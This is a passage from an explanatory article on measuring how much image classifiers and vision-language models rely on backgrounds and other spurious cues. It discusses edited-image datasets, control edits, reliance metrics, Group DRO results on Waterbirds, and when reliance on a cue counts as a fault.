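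Agarwal and colleagues also found strong evidence that backgrounds matter. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor, Emu2, to place each object in 20 settings, such as a snowy landscape and a living room. CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the resulting 33,000 pictures than on the originals. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that feed in streams).

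These edits are more extreme than the differences in CounterAnimal. Every class appeared in all 20 settings, so there are submarines in deserts and sharks in living rooms. An average over such pictures shows how much accuracy can fall, but not how much it falls on ordinary photographs. The paper also doesn't describe a control that measures how much accuracy falls when Emu2 edits a picture without changing its setting. If Emu2 blurs a slug or changes its shape, the drop will include errors that the new setting didn't cause.

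The same dataset, called COVAR, also includes versions of these pictures with a new viewpoint or a smaller object. For OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, the results were:

| Pictures | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors as a share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| New background and viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
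| New background and smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

The last column follows from the other two. A new viewpoint and a smaller object lower accuracy by about the same amount, but only the smaller object greatly increases the share of errors driven by the background. An odd viewpoint could therefore produce a gap that has little to do with the background. Object size is more complicated, because a small object is harder to recognise and also seems to make the model rely more on the background. These shares come from the same kind of map as before, so they probably also miss some of the background's influence.

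### Checking the edit

Image editors often fail to change only what they should. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes edits for a counting task, such as giving an animal a particular number of legs. Of 302 edited pictures, only 110 were good enough to use. Software can catch some failures automatically. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a program that outlines the region to be edited, lines up the original and edited pictures, and checks that most of the changed pixels lie inside that region.

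A control edit measures how the editing itself affects the model. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut out eight kinds of object, such as cars, cats and airplanes, and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. For the control, Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. On one set of photographs, six of 20 classifiers failed this check, so pasting alone often affects accuracy.

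The other 14 classifiers were right 50.3% of the time when Li matched kinds of object and background at random, and 43.7% with the hardest matching. Li had chosen that matching using other classifiers and other photographs, so the 6.6-point drop didn't come from searching for the largest effect in the same data. These were ordinary ImageNet classifiers, not zero-shot models, but the effect was as uneven as in COVAR. Most of the drop came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. For the classifiers Li used to choose the matching, accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower on buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower on clouds. Accuracy on dogs never fell by more than about 2 points.

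One can also subtract the effect of the control. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, define a model's reliance on a cue as

reliance = error rate after a misleading edit − error rate after a control edit

In one test, researchers erase an object from a picture, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask a vision-language model whether the object is there. As a control, they ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. The right answer to both questions is "no", so a model that says "yes" too readily will make errors on both. Subtracting the control error rate from the error rate for the erased object removes much of the effect of that tendency. It also removes any general effect of poor editing, but not the effect of a leftover shadow that suggests the erased object in particular.

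Mohammad and Younis tested whether results from edited pictures carry over to real ones. Across 18 models, reliance measured on the edited pictures predicted how often the models reported absent objects in unedited photographs, even after allowing for their tendency to say "yes". But reliance on one cue was a poor guide to reliance on another. Across the same models, the correlation between reliance on the scene and reliance on misleading text was −0.34, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.20.

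The methods differ mainly in what they keep the same between the two sides of the comparison:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Different photographs of one class | the class | size, pose, sharpness, other objects |
| The same photographs, weighted to a common mix | also any property that someone recorded | everything unrecorded |
| One photograph with and without its background | the object and its pose | size after cropping, errors in the outline, how natural the picture looks |
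| One object on two backgrounds | the object, if the editor leaves it alone | traces of editing, how plausible the scene is |
| A background edit and a control edit | also traces of editing, if they are similar in both | how plausible the scene is |

Comparing different photographs gives the weakest evidence of what caused a gap, but it shows errors that the model makes on real pictures. A carefully controlled edit gives much better evidence that the model relies on the feature, though the edited image may show a scene that the model would never be given.

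### When training narrows the gap

If reliance and gaps can come apart, a training method may reduce one without reducing the other. Yang and colleagues tested Group DRO, which trains a model to do better on whichever group has the highest error, on Waterbirds. Besides accuracy, they used Grad-CAM, a method that produces a rough heat map of the regions that support a label. For each picture, they calculated

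map score = overlap of the right label's map with the bird / (that overlap + overlap of the wrong label's map with the bird)

A score of 0.5 means both maps overlap equally with a box around the bird. The table gives results for the worst group, which is landbirds on water for ResNet-50 and waterbirds on land for ViT-L/14. The last row is the version of Yang and colleagues' own method that uses background labels.

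| | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: map score | ViT-L/14: accuracy | ViT-L/14: map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9% | 0.479 | 34.0% | 0.551 |
| Group DRO | 73.7% | 0.274 | 90.8% | 0.644 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 77.5% | 0.587 | 90.5% | 0.709 |

For ResNet-50, Group DRO reduced the average-minus-worst gap from 46 to 10 points, but the map score also fell. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model still relied on the background. Training can narrow the gap without reducing this reliance if it strengthens the evidence from the bird but doesn't weaken the evidence from the water. Suppose a landbird's own features favour the right label by 0.03 and the water favours the wrong one by 0.04. If training raises the 0.03 to 0.06, the model labels the bird correctly, but the water still shifts the score by 0.04.

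The map score is weak evidence that this happened. A score of 0.274 means that the wrong label's map overlaps with the bird about 2.6 times as much as the right label's map does, not that 27% of the map lies on the bird. The score can therefore fall because the wrong label's map moved onto the bird. The box around the bird also includes some background, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM may not match what the model uses. The result also isn't general, since Group DRO raised the map score for ViT-L/14.

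Controlled swaps suggest that models that rely more on a feature usually have lower worst-group accuracy. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, trained classifiers on pictures of ships in which a particular hull accompanied one label 90% of the time. They used five training methods, some designed to prevent such shortcuts, and measured how often swapping the hull changed a model's prediction. Across 45 models, this rate had a correlation of −0.94 with worst-group accuracy.

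The two measures agree closely partly because they count the same kind of error. If swapping the hull makes the model mislabel a ship, the new picture is the kind of example that worst-group accuracy measures. Neither measure would detect a hull that changed the model's scores without changing the predicted label. The experiment therefore supports using worst-group accuracy as a guide when the shortcut is known and strong enough to change labels, but it doesn't show whether training has removed the model's reliance on the shortcut.

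### When reliance is a fault

Even clear evidence of reliance doesn't show that the model is doing something wrong. Suppose a set of blurred pictures contains equal numbers of can openers and letter openers, and the tools are impossible to tell apart. A can is visible beside 30% of the can openers and 1% of the letter openers. The best possible rule is to answer "can opener" if there is a can and "letter opener" if there isn't. It is right in

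0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 99% = 64.5%

of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But its accuracy on can openers is 100% with a can and 0% without one, which is the largest gap possible. This is an extreme case of the point that Pfohl and colleagues make about medical models, that the best predictor can still have very different accuracy across groups.

The same rule would fail in a shop's catalogue that shows every tool on a white background, because it would classify every can opener as a letter opener. So whether the can is a useful clue or a spurious feature depends partly on where people will use the model and partly on what the label is supposed to mean. Yang and colleagues distinguish between a model missing a boat because there is no water and missing a taxi because the taxi isn't yellow. They regard yellow as a legitimate part of recognising taxis, but one that the model has overemphasised.

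Even with more precise measurements of reliance, a person still has to judge whether the model should use the feature. In a classifier for 26 types of ship, Mohammad and Younis found that the hull accounted for about 46% of the model's sensitivity to swapped parts. They used swaps between ships of the same type as a control, so this is much more direct evidence of reliance than an accuracy gap. But they don't conclude that the model should ignore the hull, because some types of ship may have different hulls. A developer who wanted to remove that reliance would first need to ask someone who knows ships whether the hull helps to identify them.
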